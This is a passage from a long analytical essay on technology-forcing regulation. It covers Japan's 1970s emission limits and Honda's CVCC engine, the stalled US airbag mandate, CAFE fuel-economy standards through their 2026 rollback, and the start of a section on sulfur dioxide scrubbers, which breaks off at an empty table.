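Japan's seven largest cities, all under left-wing leaders who opposed the national government, set up a committee to question the carmakers. One member thought it suspicious that Toyota and Nissan, with far more staff than Honda, claimed they could get no lower than 1.0 or 1.1 grams. In October the committee concluded that the original limit, or one close to it, was achievable. It wrote that "technological advancement is possible only under strong pressures from the government".

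Early that December, a national advisory council still recommended a limit of 0.6 grams for 1976 and gave no date for 0.25 grams. Days later the prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, resigned over a financial scandal. His successor, Takeo Miki, had run the Environment Agency and was promoting himself as a clean politician. Miki told the council to reconsider, and on December 27 it set the 0.25-gram limit for 1978.

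In June 1977, Toyota began selling a car that met the standard, and Nissan followed in July. Both used the three-way catalyst. In October 1976, GM's president had told the *New York Times* that GM would build its 1978 cars to the 1977 standards even if the government closed its plants or jailed him.

Honda's engine had therefore helped the cities defend a limit that the engine itself could not meet. Toyota licensed the design but sold its own version for only a year, and Honda eventually switched to catalysts as well.

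### Did the losing engine hasten the winning one?

Zhu and colleagues argue that Honda's CVCC engine brought forward the three-way catalyst by helping to prevent another postponement of the deadline. This is right only if the engine did help to prevent a postponement and the deadline sped up work on the catalyst.

There is good evidence that the deadline mattered. Toyota had been studying catalysts since the late 1960s, but after December 1974 both companies moved engineers off other projects, including new models. A former Toyota manager told the researchers that his team worked seven days a week from early morning until midnight. In the United States, Congress kept delaying the equivalent limit, which did not apply nationwide until 1994.

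It is harder to show that Honda's engine saved the deadline. The cities had severe smog and a political quarrel with the government, so they would probably have fought a postponement anyway. Miki came to power because of a scandal unrelated to cars. American officials had seen the same engine and still postponed their limits, and Zhu and colleagues concede that it seems to have had little effect on American policy. But the cities' committee relied heavily on the engine. Without it, the committee would have had to contradict almost the entire industry on an engineering question with no working car as evidence.

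The study also overstates Japan's lead by treating Toyota's and Nissan's systems as the first of their kind. Volvo had already begun selling cars with a three-way catalyst and an oxygen sensor in California for the 1977 model year. The catalyst depended on progress in sensors and electronic fuel injection, which was under way in several countries. Honda's engine probably helped bring the three-way catalyst into ordinary Japanese cars some years earlier, but there is little reason to think it hastened the catalyst's invention.

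### California's imperfect devices

In 1964, California had already forced carmakers to fit emission controls a year before they had said they could, by approving devices from four outside suppliers.

The four devices were not very good. Justice Department lawyers later reviewed the episode in a memorandum that the Senate Committee on Public Works reprinted. American Motors tested the device that the lawyers thought was perhaps the best of the four, and the company's engineer said that the suppliers "fell flat on their face". J. B. Askew, who had chaired the state's certification board, testified that the board was not satisfied with the devices and that the carmakers' own systems worked better. The board had approved the devices to force the carmakers to install those systems.

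The devices mattered mainly as a threat, much as Honda's engine later did in Japan. The threat was credible because the law gave certification an automatic legal effect. The 1970 Clean Air Act had no such provision, which is one reason there was still a case for a suspension after Honda passed the test.

California's success hurt the suppliers. According to Miller and Solomon, those who left the business said the state's process was too unreliable to justify the investment. A regulator that repeatedly uses outside companies this way will eventually find none willing to invest.

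### Why a rival speaks up, and what can stop it

Companies know far more than regulators about what they can build. In 1958 a GM researcher found that as much unburned fuel could evaporate from a car as came out of its tailpipe, and in 1961 another GM employee patented a way to control it. According to the Justice Department memorandum, GM did not decide to start a development program until September 1964, after California had moved toward regulating evaporation. Outsiders could read the patent but could not easily tell what a production version would cost or how soon GM could make one.

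If every company says that a limit is impossible to meet, the regulator may postpone it, which saves them all money. But a company that can comply more cheaply than its competitors may do better if the limit takes effect. Suppose compliance costs one carmaker $100 per car and the others $300. The others have to raise their prices or accept lower profits, so the first can raise its price by more than $100 and still keep its customers. It may also earn license fees and a better reputation. Suppliers have a simpler motive, because a requirement creates a market for their products. DuPont later had a similar interest in substitutes for chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

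One company's disclosure can also prompt others to make their own. American carmakers had criticized California's ultra-low-emission standard, adopted in 1990, as unrealistically expensive. In January 1995 Honda announced that it could meet the standard with a gasoline engine at reasonable cost. A Ford spokesperson responded that "probably all manufacturers" had some vehicles that met it. After saying this, Ford could no longer plausibly call the standard impossible, though the claim was easy to make after Honda's announcement and did not show that Ford could meet the standard cheaply across its range.

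Collusion can remove a company's incentive to reveal a better method. In 1955 American carmakers agreed to share their patents on pollution controls. In the example above, sharing would bring everyone's cost down to $100, and the company with the better method would gain nothing by revealing it. The Justice Department's lawyers thought the agreement explained why carmakers did so little with promising approaches, since none had to fear that a competitor's exclusive device would become compulsory. *Time for a U-Turn* (Cooke, 2017), a report for the advocacy group the Union of Concerned Scientists, says that Ford publicized an early exhaust device in 1957, then played it down after GM and Chrysler complained of a "breach of promise". The 1969 antitrust suit also accused the companies of agreeing to tell California that exhaust controls were impossible before 1967, but the suit was settled,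 so no court decided whether they had.

The method also fails when no outsider can enter the market or risk contradicting the companies already in it. Honda could contradict the American carmakers because it sold cars directly to the public, but a parts supplier has to sell to those same carmakers, as Engelhard found when Chrysler turned down its catalysts.

A demonstration can also mislead if the rival has solved an easier problem. Japan's cities treated an engine that could reach about 0.6 grams as evidence that 0.25 was achievable. The lower limit did prove achievable, but only because Toyota and Nissan met it with a different technology. Regulators would have the same problem with a safeguard that one AI developer had demonstrated only on its own models. Honda's conversions suggest that testing the rival's method on a competitor's product would partly solve this. Such a test can show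 whether the method works on that product, but not how long the competitor would need to adopt it across its whole range.

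## The airbag mandate of 1970 and why it stalled

In November 1970, just before Congress ordered a 90% cut in car emissions, the US Department of Transportation required carmakers to protect people in crashes with technology that was not yet on the market. Lee and colleagues describe the two mandates as close to an ideal "natural experiment" for historians. Both applied to the same industry, which fought them, and their deadlines were only a few years apart. Most 1975 cars had catalytic converters, but airbags did not become common until around 1990.

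### The passive-restraint rule

The road-safety agency that Congress created in 1966, soon renamed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), first required seat belts, but few people wore them. Douglas Toms, the agency's head, said in 1970 that 20 to 30% of people used lap belts and about 4% used shoulder belts. NHTSA therefore decided to require passive restraints, which protect people without requiring them to do anything.

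The rule was a performance standard. In a head-on crash into a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour, the forces on the dummies inside the car had to stay below set injury limits without belts that a person would have to fasten. Front seats had to pass by July 1973 and rear seats by July 1974.

NHTSA officials had the airbag in mind, although the agency did not name a device. A sensor detects the sudden deceleration of a crash and releases gas into a folded bag in the steering wheel or dashboard. The bag fills in a fraction of a second, spreads the force over the head and chest, and then deflates.

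An inventor had applied for a patent on the airbag in 1952, and Ford had been developing it with the supplier Eaton, but it was not ready. Albaum (2005) writes in *Safety Sells* that Ford's chief body engineer tried to demonstrate an airbag outside a government hearing in August 1969, but nothing happened when he pressed the button. Albaum was an insurance executive and had been on the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which campaigned for airbags and supported his book, but he sets out the carmakers' arguments in detail.

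GM was more optimistic about airbags than Ford. Its president, Edward Cole, disliked seat belts, and in 1970 the company offered to make airbags standard on all its 1975 cars.

### A deadline that kept moving

The government issued about 60 rulemaking notices on occupant protection, according to *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (White, 1983), the Supreme Court opinion that later reviewed them. These were the main changes.

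| Date | Who acted | Passive-restraint requirement |
|---|---|---|
| November 1970 | NHTSA | Front seats by July 1973, rear seats by July 1974 |
| March 1971 | NHTSA | Front seats by August 1973, all seats by August 1975 |
| October 1971 | NHTSA, after President Nixon intervened | Front seats by August 1975 |
| 1975 | NHTSA | Front seats by August 1976 |
| December 1976 | Transportation Secretary Coleman | None, but a trial on up to 500,000 cars |
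| 1977 | Transportation Secretary Adams | Large cars from model year 1982, all cars by 1984 |
| April 1981 | NHTSA | Large cars one year later |
| Late 1981 | NHTSA | None |
| 1984 | Transportation Secretary Dole | 10% of 1987 models, rising to all 1990 models |

Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca met Nixon in the Oval Office in April 1971. Ford complained about pollution controls and Iacocca about the cost of airbags. Nixon answered Ford with generalities, but on airbags he told his adviser John Ehrlichman to talk to the transportation secretary, John Volpe. Ehrlichman later testified that Nixon had told him to have the airbag rule stopped, and that Volpe had objected strenuously. That October, NHTSA postponed the requirement by two years.

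Most of the carmakers had also gone to court. In December 1972 a federal appeals court confirmed that NHTSA could require companies to develop new technology, but two of the three judges found the test dummy too loosely specified. Its neck was not flexible enough, for example, and NHTSA had set no criteria for how to build the head, so two laboratories could test the same car and get different results. NHTSA had to adopt a better dummy, which GM had helped design, before it could enforce the rule. The emissions law didn't have this problem because the EPA and the carmakers had an agreed way to measure exhaust.

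### The seat-belt interlock

The October 1971 postponement gave carmakers an alternative for cars built between August 1973 and August 1975. They could fit an interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Ford was the interlock's main promoter.

The interlock increased belt use. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety observed 44% of city drivers wearing both lap and shoulder belts in cars that had it, compared with 8% in cars with only a buzzer and a warning light. But drivers hated it. Faulty interlocks stranded people, and many owners had mechanics disconnect the device. In August 1974 the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to ban the requirement. The final law, signed that October, also gave Congress the power to veto any future rule that required more than seat belts.

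The backlash hurt the airbag too, although drivers don't have to do anything to use one. In 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman said he was "convinced that the airbag technically does work", but he expected the public to reject it and Congress to overturn a mandate. He suspended the requirement and proposed a large public trial instead.

GM had already run a smaller trial. It built 1,000 Chevrolets with airbags in 1973 and then offered airbags as an option on some large cars. It could make 100,000 systems a year but sold only 10,243 between 1974 and 1976, and said it lost $250 on each. The oil crisis had cut demand for large cars, which explains some of the shortfall. A *Wall Street Journal* survey found that many dealers discouraged buyers, and GM's president later admitted that the company "didn't really push" the option. A study for NHTSA found no lack of commitment by GM itself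 and attributed the low sales to uncommitted dealers and customers' doubts.

By 1975 the main potential suppliers had stopped production work on airbags, and most had suspended investment in research. GM had spent $60 million preparing for a requirement that its competitors never had to meet, which was the position Judge Leventhal had feared for Ford in the emissions case.

### State Farm and the return of airbags

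Coleman's successor, Brock Adams, restored the mandate in 1977. NHTSA expected 60% of new cars to have airbags and 40% to have automatic seat belts, which attach to the door and close around the occupant. But automatic belts were cheaper, and by 1981 carmakers planned to use them in about 99% of cars. Most of these belts would be easy to detach, and a driver who detached one would be no better protected than one who left an ordinary belt unbuckled. The Reagan administration concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion for little benefit, and withdrew it.

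State Farm and other insurers, who pay for crash injuries, sued NHTSA for revoking the rule. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that the agency had acted arbitrarily. All the justices agreed that NHTSA should at least have considered requiring airbags alone, because if detachable belts did not work, the obvious response was to stop accepting them. Justice White wrote that an agency must justify revoking a rule more fully than it must justify never having acted. The ruling did not require airbags, but it made it harder for NHTSA to abandon them.

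In 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a new rule that she would drop if enough states made people wear seat belts. Nearly all states eventually passed such laws, but the rule stayed in force. A later change made airbags easier to introduce by letting companies combine a driver's airbag with an ordinary passenger belt. Chrysler made driver airbags standard on its American-built cars in 1988, and Ford began installing them in 1989. In 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars by September 1997 and in light trucks a year later.

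### Why airbags took so much longer

Gerard and Lave attribute the different outcomes to how the government carried out the two mandates, not to the complexity or cost of the devices. Congress had put the emissions deadlines into law, so any delay beyond the EPA's single one-year suspension required a new act of Congress. NHTSA had set the airbag deadline itself and could change it. Carmakers therefore had more reason to build catalyst factories than airbag factories.

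Nixon's meeting with Ford and Iacocca fits this argument well. He heard their complaints about airbags and emission controls on the same morning, but only the airbag rule was controlled by officials he could instruct. The costs were also fairly similar. GM priced its airbag system at $218 in 1975, compared with the roughly $160 forecast for that year's emission controls.

Lee and colleagues reply that Gerard and Lave treat the technology as a "black box". GM's sale of a few airbags in the 1970s does not prove that the industry could have put reliable ones in every car, especially since carmakers and suppliers had to develop the system together. This objection has some merit, because an airbag that goes off by mistake can injure someone, whereas a failed catalyst lets out dirty exhaust. Engineers also had to adapt the sensors and bags to each model, which was particularly difficult for small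 cars.

Lee and colleagues' patent data are less helpful to their case. They found 6,357 car-safety patents from 1968 to 1998, about three times as many as for emission control. The totals don't show which problem was harder, because the safety search also covered tires, bumpers and door locks. But after accounting for compliance costs and the general trend in car patents, airbag patenting was unusually high from 1971 to 1973 and unusually low from 1974 to 1988. If the technology had simply been too hard, companies that still expected a mandate would probably have kept working on it. Instead, patenting fell as the deadline moved further away, as we would expect if Gerard and Lave are right.

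Airbag patenting did not recover when Adams restored the mandate in 1977, but seat-belt patenting was unusually high from 1978 to 1980. Carmakers seem to have taken the new deadline seriously enough to look for a cheaper way to meet it than airbags.

The policy scholar John Graham argues that the airbag returned mainly because customers had become more willing to pay for safety by the late 1980s. Lee and colleagues dispute this because airbag patents rose with the cost of complying with safety rules. But their cost figures include the airbags themselves, and by the early 1990s companies were installing airbags faster than the law required. The correlation could therefore reflect demand as much as regulation.

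Albaum combines the two explanations. Airbags had sold poorly for GM in the 1970s and for Mercedes-Benz in Europe in the early 1980s, and he thinks they would probably have disappeared without government support. The 1984 rule put enough of them on the road for the news media to report on people they had saved, and demand followed. European buyers then wanted them too, although Europe had no mandate. This is the most convincing account of the airbag's return, but it leaves open whether a determined carmaker could have created the same demand earlier.

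### The harm to children and small adults

Airbags also provide some of the best evidence for waiting. NHTSA estimated that by January 2004 they had saved nearly 14,000 people in the United States. But they had killed 81 drivers and 11 adult passengers, mostly in low-speed crashes. Small women were at particular risk because they sat close to the steering wheel. Before 1997, passenger airbags killed more children under 13 than they saved.

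GM warned in 1969 that an inflating airbag could throw a child near the dashboard backward with lethal force, and Ford reported a similar problem the next year. Supporters of the mandate tended to play down this danger. In 1975 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed 4,602 children in cars and reported that only 123 were sitting or standing where an inflating airbag would hit them early.

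The test itself contributed to the harm. It required a bag to stop an unbelted adult dummy at 30 miles per hour, so bags had to inflate with great force, even though many real crashes were slower and many passengers were smaller. Engineers design bags to pass the required test, and this one did not measure the danger to children.

The regulators had also overestimated the benefits. In 1973 four GM engineers reviewed 706 fatal crashes and estimated that airbags alone would have saved 18% of the victims, compared with 31% for lap and shoulder belts if people wore them. Allstate, an insurer that favored airbags, called the sample biased. In 1984 NHTSA assumed that airbags alone would prevent 20 to 40% of front-seat deaths. In 2001 the agency found that they cut driver deaths by 14%, closer to GM's estimate.

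Requiring people to wear seat belts was a cheaper alternative to airbags. After the Australian state of Victoria did so in 1970, 75% of people in its cities wore them, and vehicle occupant deaths there fell 24% in nine months. American carmakers wanted similar laws, but state legislatures refused to pass them until Dole's rule gave the industry and the states a reason to act.

If NHTSA had kept its original deadline, carmakers would have put early airbags into millions of cars when few people wore belts and children often rode unrestrained in front. Many more children might have died. Even after the long delay, passenger airbags endangered children when they spread in the 1990s. Suppliers had cut back their research, and by April 1976 airbags had inflated in only 89 crashes, too few to show how they performed in ordinary use. Coleman's trial might have revealed the danger while far fewer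 cars had airbags, but Adams canceled it as unnecessary.

### Who should be able to delay

NHTSA could postpone its rule by publishing a notice, so carmakers only had to persuade the agency, the transportation secretary or the president. The emissions deadlines were set by statute, so delaying them took a public vote in Congress. When Congress did delay them in 1977, the industry was already mass-producing catalysts, so a statutory deadline can have its main effect before legislators weaken it.

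Courts also influenced what carmakers could expect. Mashaw and Harfst found that severe losses in court helped push NHTSA away from writing rules and toward recalling defective cars. The State Farm decision, by contrast, made it harder for an agency to withdraw a rule it had already issued.

Airbags killed some children, which is a reason not to write every detail of a mandate into statute. When the deaths came to light, NHTSA changed its crash test, which allowed carmakers to sell less forceful airbags from the 1998 model year. Deaths from airbags declined, partly because of campaigns to put children in the back seat. If Congress had written the original test into law, that correction would probably have taken longer. A legislature can set the deadline itself, so that only it can approve a delay, and still let the regulator revise the test when evidence of harm appears.

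## US fuel-economy standards and what they changed in cars

Five years after the Clean Air Act, Congress set the car industry another demanding target, this time to save oil. World oil prices had tripled in 1973–74. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 required each carmaker's new cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon (mpg) by 1985, about 75% more than the 1975 average of 15.8. Congress wrote the car target into the statute but let the Department of Transportation set the target for light trucks, such as pickups and vans, through NHTSA, the agency already struggling with airbags. These Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards required little invention, but they changed how carmakers used existing technology.

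### How the average works

CAFE is a performance standard for a company's whole fleet, so a carmaker may sell a car with terrible mileage if its other cars make up for it. The law uses a harmonic average, weighted by sales. It divides the number of cars by the fuel they would burn if each drove one mile:

fleet average = total cars sold ÷ sum of (sales of each model ÷ that model's mpg)

Suppose a company sells 100,000 large cars that get 20 mpg and 100,000 small cars that get 40 mpg. If each car is driven one mile, the large cars burn 5,000 gallons and the small cars 2,500. Dividing 200,000 miles by 7,500 gallons gives 26.7 mpg, less than the simple average of 30. The company misses the 27.5 mpg standard by 0.8 mpg. The original fine was $5 per car for each tenth of a mile per gallon below the standard, so the company would owe $40 on every car it sold, or $8 million.

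The company could comply by raising the large car from 20 to 21 mpg or the small car from 40 to 44 mpg. It could also cut the small car's price until that model made up about 55% of sales. Under the formula, improving the least efficient models counts most, because they burn most of the fuel.

| Decided | By | Average required |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Congress | Cars: 18 mpg in 1978, rising to 27.5 by 1985 |
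| 1985–86 | NHTSA | Cars: 26 mpg for 1986–88 |
| 2007 | Congress | Cars and light trucks together: 35 mpg by 2020 |
| 2009 | Obama administration | 35.5 mpg by 2016 |
| 2012 | Obama administration | Equivalent of 54.5 mpg by 2025 |
| 2024 | Biden administration | 50.4 mpg by 2031 |
| 2026 | Trump administration | 34.9 mpg by 2031 |

The car standard returned to 27.5 mpg in 1990 and stayed there for two decades. From 1995 through the end of the Clinton presidency, Congress barred NHTSA from setting new standards. The truck standard rose only from 20 mpg in 1990 to 20.7 in 2004. Later standards vary with vehicle size, so a company that sells larger vehicles gets an easier target. The 54.5 mpg figure in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Brief History of US Fuel Efficiency Standards* assumes that carmakers meet a greenhouse-gas limit entirely by improving mileage, so it is not directly comparable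 with the 50.4 mpg figure.

Carmakers had sued to stop stricter rules, but in 2009 and 2011 they stood beside President Obama as he announced them. Access Magazine's *New Automobile Regulations* (2015) attributes the change partly to their wish for certainty. GM and Chrysler had also just gone through bankruptcy with federal support, which left them in a poor position to object.

### What carmakers changed

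Carmakers began with the quickest changes. *Unused power surge compromises U.S. road vehicles sustainability* (2026) shows that the power of new cars dropped sharply in 1975, three years before the first standard applied. Weight fell in 1978 and 1979, once companies had redesigned the bodies. *Why CAFE Worked* (Greene, 1997), written for the US Department of Energy, reports that the average American-made car lost 1,070 pounds between 1975 and 1983, nearly a quarter of its weight.

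Front-wheel drive puts the engine close to the wheels it turns. Extra gears let the engine run nearer its most efficient speed, and a lock-up device stops an automatic transmission from slipping at highway speed. These features were common by the early 1980s and almost universal by 1990. Fuel injection, which measures out fuel more exactly, replaced carburetors over roughly the same period. Turbochargers, which use exhaust gas to force more air into a small engine, spread much more slowly, and by 2004 only about 6% of new cars had one or a similar device. Hybrids, which add an electric motor and recharge its battery when the car coasts, came later still.

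Most of this technology already existed in 1975. Citroën had sold front-wheel-drive cars since 1934, GM had sold turbocharged cars in 1962, and Volkswagen had offered electronic fuel injection since the late 1960s. Emissions limits also helped spread fuel injection, through the three-way catalyst. Toyota launched its first hybrid in 1997 in Japan, where the American standards did not apply. CAFE's clearest technical effects were the redesign of large American cars to weigh less and the rapid spread of better transmissions.

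That was largely what the government intended. According to Greene, officials studied the available technology and held hearings to check that companies could meet the targets at reasonable cost. CAFE was therefore a much milder form of technology forcing than the 1970 Clean Air Act.

### Standards or fuel prices?

Gasoline prices rose in the same years as the early standards, so mileage would have improved somewhat even without the standards. Greene (1990) tried to separate the two influences in *CAFE OR PRICE?*, using 15 sets of manufacturers' data from 1978 to 1989. In the model, a carmaker loses money if it misses either the standard or the mileage that buyers want at current fuel prices, so it chooses the mileage that minimizes the combined loss. On this model, the standards affected mileage perhaps twice as much as gasoline prices did.

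The economist Robert Crandall and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in 1986, calculating that gasoline prices alone explained almost all of the improvement up to 1983. Greene replied that companies already well above the coming standards had responded only weakly to prices. For them, a 10% price rise eventually increased their cars' mileage by about 2%.

Light trucks offer another comparison, because their buyers paid the same fuel prices but the trucks faced looser standards. They lost only 250 pounds, or 6% of their weight, from 1975 to 1983. This supports Greene, though trucks have to carry loads, and a separate "gas-guzzler" tax applied from 1980 to inefficient cars but not to trucks.

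Greene, Sims and Muratori (2020) estimated in *Two trillion gallons* that better mileage had saved about 2 trillion gallons of gasoline by the end of 2018. They credited four-fifths of the savings to standards and one-fifth to higher prices. Greene also worked on the earlier study, so the two are not independent. But new cars still averaged 28.5 mpg a decade after oil prices collapsed in 1986, and mileage should have fallen back if prices had been the main cause.

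### Where the technical progress went

Mileage stalled after the 1980s, but cars kept improving in other ways. In *Automobiles on Steroids*, the economist Knittel (2009) used data on nearly every model sold from 1980 to 2006 to estimate the mileage that a car of a given weight and power could achieve each year. In simplified form:

ln(mpg) = T + a·ln(weight) + b·ln(horsepower) + c·ln(torque) + other features

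Torque is the engine's turning force. The term T has a separate value for each year and rises when cars of the same weight and power get better mileage. For passenger cars, a 10% cut in weight was associated with about 4% better mileage, and a 10% cut in horsepower with about 2.6% better mileage.

Knittel found that if weight and power had stayed at their 1980 levels, mileage could have risen by nearly 50% by 2006, but it rose by 15%. The published version, *Automobiles on steroids* (2011), puts the potential gain at nearly 60%. On either estimate, only about a third of the progress went into mileage, and the rest went into making vehicles heavier and more powerful. Over the period, the Honda Accord's weight rose by more than 50% and its horsepower almost tripled.

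T would also rise if carmakers spent more on efficient parts, so it may not measure technical progress alone. Knittel thinks the estimate is more likely too low than too high, because studies in Spain, Britain and the Netherlands found that quality-adjusted car prices fell.

Fuel-efficiency technology improved fastest in the early 1980s, when standards were rising and gasoline was expensive, so the standards may have encouraged some innovation. But engineers kept improving it through years of flat standards. Much of the technology needed for compliance would therefore have improved anyway. Without a rising standard, carmakers used the improvements mostly to sell bigger and faster vehicles.

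### Predicted and actual costs

Cooke reports that in 1975 GM's president, E. M. Estes, predicted that under the new law the largest car to sell in volume would probably be smaller, lighter and less powerful than a compact Chevrolet Nova. Cars did become lighter, but buyers barely moved to smaller ones, as measured by interior space. Greene attributes only about half a mile per gallon of the improvement in fuel economy since 1975 to changes in what people bought, and the rest to technology and design.

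Greene and Liu estimated that changes in cars between 1978 and 1985 cost the average buyer about $500 and brought slightly more than that in benefits. Profits at GM, Ford and Chrysler fell from an average of 5.5% of revenue in 1960–77 to 1.5% afterward. But after accounting for slower economic growth and foreign competition, Greene found no significant link between the decline and the standards.

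Carmakers' choices give another measure of cost. CAFE gives companies a mileage bonus for cars that can also run on ethanol, even if the owner never buys any. Anderson and Sallee (2011) reasoned in *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation* that a company will use this loophole until it costs as much as improving mileage, so the loophole's visible cost reveals the cost of real improvements. A 2009 version of the work estimated that one extra mile per gallon cost $8 to $18 in lost profit per vehicle, well below the fine of at least $50. This estimate applies to a small change after years of flat standards, and a large, fast increase would cost more for each mile per gallon gained.

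Regulators seem to have been too optimistic about the 2012–16 standards. *Have US Fuel Economy and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Standards Improved Social Welfare?* (2020), a working paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, found that they had relied on favorable assumptions about fuel prices and technology and had assumed that performance would not suffer. But carmakers achieved most of the improvement by giving up horsepower, which was 30% lower than it would have been under the old standards. The paper still concluded that the standards were worthwhile, at a cost of $6 per metric ton of carbon dioxide. Cooke reports that a 2016 government review found costs lower than expected. Both findings could be right, because the cost of parts doesn't include what buyers would have paid for a faster car.

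The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, claims that the standards add at least $3,800 to the price of a new vehicle. It bases this partly on rising car prices, which also reflect larger vehicles and more equipment.

### Trucks, crashes and fuel taxes

The gap between the car and truck standards held back overall fuel economy more as Americans bought more trucks. CAFE counts sport-utility vehicles as trucks, and light trucks' share of sales rose from about 20% in 1980 to 51% in 2004. Over those years, mileage rose by almost 20% for cars and 16% for trucks, but by less than 6.5% for the two combined.

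Critics argue that strict car standards pushed buyers into trucks. Greene answers that the shift began earlier and owed much to the minivan, the sport-utility vehicle and changes in family life, though he concedes that nobody can settle the question. Whatever caused the shift, the looser truck standard made it more harmful. Greene estimates that equally demanding truck standards would have raised the average fuel economy of all new vehicles by about 1 mpg by 1996. He traces the difference in standards to Congress's decision to put the car target in the statute and leave trucks to the department. The airbag mandate had also suffered from being left to the department.

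Crash safety is a more serious objection, since a lighter car protects its occupants less well. A 1997 NHTSA study estimated that taking 100 pounds off every car, and shrinking it in proportion, would increase deaths by 1.1%, while taking 100 pounds off every light truck would reduce them by 0.3%, because lighter trucks do less damage to whatever they hit. The Heritage Foundation's *Auto Cafe Standards* argues that each buyer should decide how to trade safety against mileage. But a buyer who chooses a heavier vehicle also increases the risk to everyone else on the road.

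Greene notes that the heaviest cars almost disappeared between 1975 and 1991 and that the lightest also became rarer, so colliding cars tended to be closer in weight. Death rates kept falling, but belts and other improvements were saving lives at the same time, so the decline doesn't prove that lighter cars were harmless. Some people probably died because cars were lighter. But critics who credit fuel prices with all of the improvement in mileage before 1983 can't also blame the standards for the weight that cars lost in those years.

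Most economists would prefer a fuel tax to a mileage standard, because a tax affects old cars as well as new ones and gives people a reason to drive less. A standard makes each mile cheaper and so encourages driving, but this rebound effect is small. Fuel use equals miles driven times gallons per mile, so if a 10% cut in fuel cost per mile leads people to drive 2% more, about 80% of the fuel saving remains. Greene estimates that the long-run loss is about 20% of the saving.

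Greene also doubts that buyers respond well to fuel prices. A more efficient car costs more, which offsets most of the fuel savings, so the net benefit to the buyer varied by only about $100 over a range of 5 to 10 mpg. Few buyers will study the figures for so small a gain. Redesigning every model for such indifferent customers is a huge gamble for a carmaker. A standard makes every company take the risk together, which reduces it. If one model's price rises by 1%, it loses about 5% of its sales, but if all cars' prices rise by 1%, total sales fall by only about 1%.

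That explains why a standard can succeed where a modest tax would do little, but it does not show that a standard is cheaper than a high tax. In Britain, where fuel costs much more, Honda sold the 2009 Accord with smaller engines than in the United States, and with a diesel option. Greene recommends using a standard and a tax together.

### The rollback of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, Congress cut the fines for missing CAFE standards to zero, though the standards remained law. Carmakers that beat the standards can sell credits to those that miss them, but without fines, carmakers have little reason to buy credits.

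NHTSA then lowered the standards themselves in *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), signed on September 25. The new average of 34.9 mpg for 2031 is about what the 2007 law had required by 2020. The administration argues that the Biden standards illegally forced companies to build electric cars. The dispute depends partly on how the statute's phrase "maximum feasible" is interpreted. California had separately used a sales quota to push carmakers toward electric cars.

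The Transportation Department expects the rule to cut the average price of a new vehicle by $1,300. But Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026) reports that the department's own analysis also includes $1,600 in extra gasoline costs. Claims Journal's *US Finalizes New Lower Fuel Economy Standards in Boost For Gas-Powered Vehicles* (2026) reports that fuel prices have risen sharply since the war with Iran began in February. That makes the tradeoff look worse for buyers. The department also predicts that cheaper new cars will save 1,900 lives, presumably by replacing older, less safe ones.

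The rule lowers the standard starting with 2022 models. Carmakers sold those cars years ago, so the lower standard cannot change them. It helps companies that fell short but not those that spent money to comply.

Chrysler made this complaint in 1985, when Ford and GM asked NHTSA to relax the 27.5 mpg standard. Chrysler had already complied, and its head, Lee Iacocca, defended the regulation, though he had lobbied Nixon against airbags while at Ford. NHTSA sided with Ford and GM. Greene suggests the agency wanted to spare carmakers after oil prices fell unexpectedly, but it first lowered the standard in October 1985, before the 1986 price collapse.

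Such decisions also encourage regulatory hold-up before the next deadline. Suppose a carmaker can comply early for $100 per car, or wait and comply in a hurry for $150 if the standard survives. If the government drops the standard, waiting costs nothing. Waiting therefore has the lower expected cost if the carmaker thinks the chance of a rollback is more than one in three.

Federal fuel-economy policy has changed direction after each of the last three changes of president, and a new car takes years to design. A future NHTSA could raise the standards again, but only Congress could restore the fines.

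## Sulfur dioxide scrubbers and the fall in their cost

Sulfur dioxide irritates the lungs and causes acid rain, and most US emissions come from power plants. Scrubbers remove it from a plant's smoke, but a power company gains almost nothing from this, so it buys a scrubber only if the government limits its emissions or charges for them. This makes it easier to judge what would have happened without regulation than it was with fuel economy, because drivers will pay something for better mileage even without a standard. In 1971 only three commercial scrubbers were running at American power plants. By 2004 about 30% of the country's coal-fired capacity had them, and a new one cost about half as much as in 1976.

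### How a wet limestone scrubber works

Coal is roughly 0.5% to 5% sulfur by weight, and burning it turns most of the sulfur into sulfur dioxide. In a wet scrubber, the exhaust gas passes through a tower where nozzles spray it with a slurry of ground limestone and water. The sulfur dioxide dissolves in the droplets and reacts with the limestone. Air blown into the liquid supplies oxygen, and the product is gypsum, which the company can sell for wallboard or bury. Rubin, Yeh and colleagues (2004), in *Experience curves for power plant emission control technologies*, give the overall reaction:

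SO₂ + CaCO₃ + ½O₂ + 2H₂O → CaSO₄·2H₂O + CO₂

A dry scrubber sprays a mist of lime and water that evaporates in the hot gas and leaves a powder. It is cheaper than a wet scrubber, but early models removed only 70 to 80% of the sulfur dioxide, while wet scrubbers typically removed about 90%. Today's wet scrubbers can remove 98%.

The reaction is simple, but early operators could not control where the solids formed. When the liquid held more calcium salts than could stay dissolved, crystals grew on the walls, the nozzles, and the baffles that catch droplets before the gas leaves. If operators added too little limestone, the liquid became acidic enough to eat through steel. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) reports that crews sometimes had to stop a unit after a few days and clear it with shovels, jackhammers or dynamite. One power company regularly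 assigned about 40 people per shift to get a unit back into service within 24 hours.

The problems with early scrubbers varied widely between plants. In *The Influence of Government Actions on Innovative Activities* (2001), Taylor summarizes evidence on five scrubbers from a 1973 EPA hearing. Two large commercial units had clogged baffles, corrosion and broken fans or pumps. Another unit, which was the same size as one of these but used lime instead of limestone, had none of these faults.

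### The rules from 1971 to 1990

Under the 1970 Clean Air Act, states decided how much existing plants had to cut their emissions to meet national air-quality standards, while the EPA set emission limits for new plants. The limits in the table are in pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat in the fuel.

| Year | Plants covered | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
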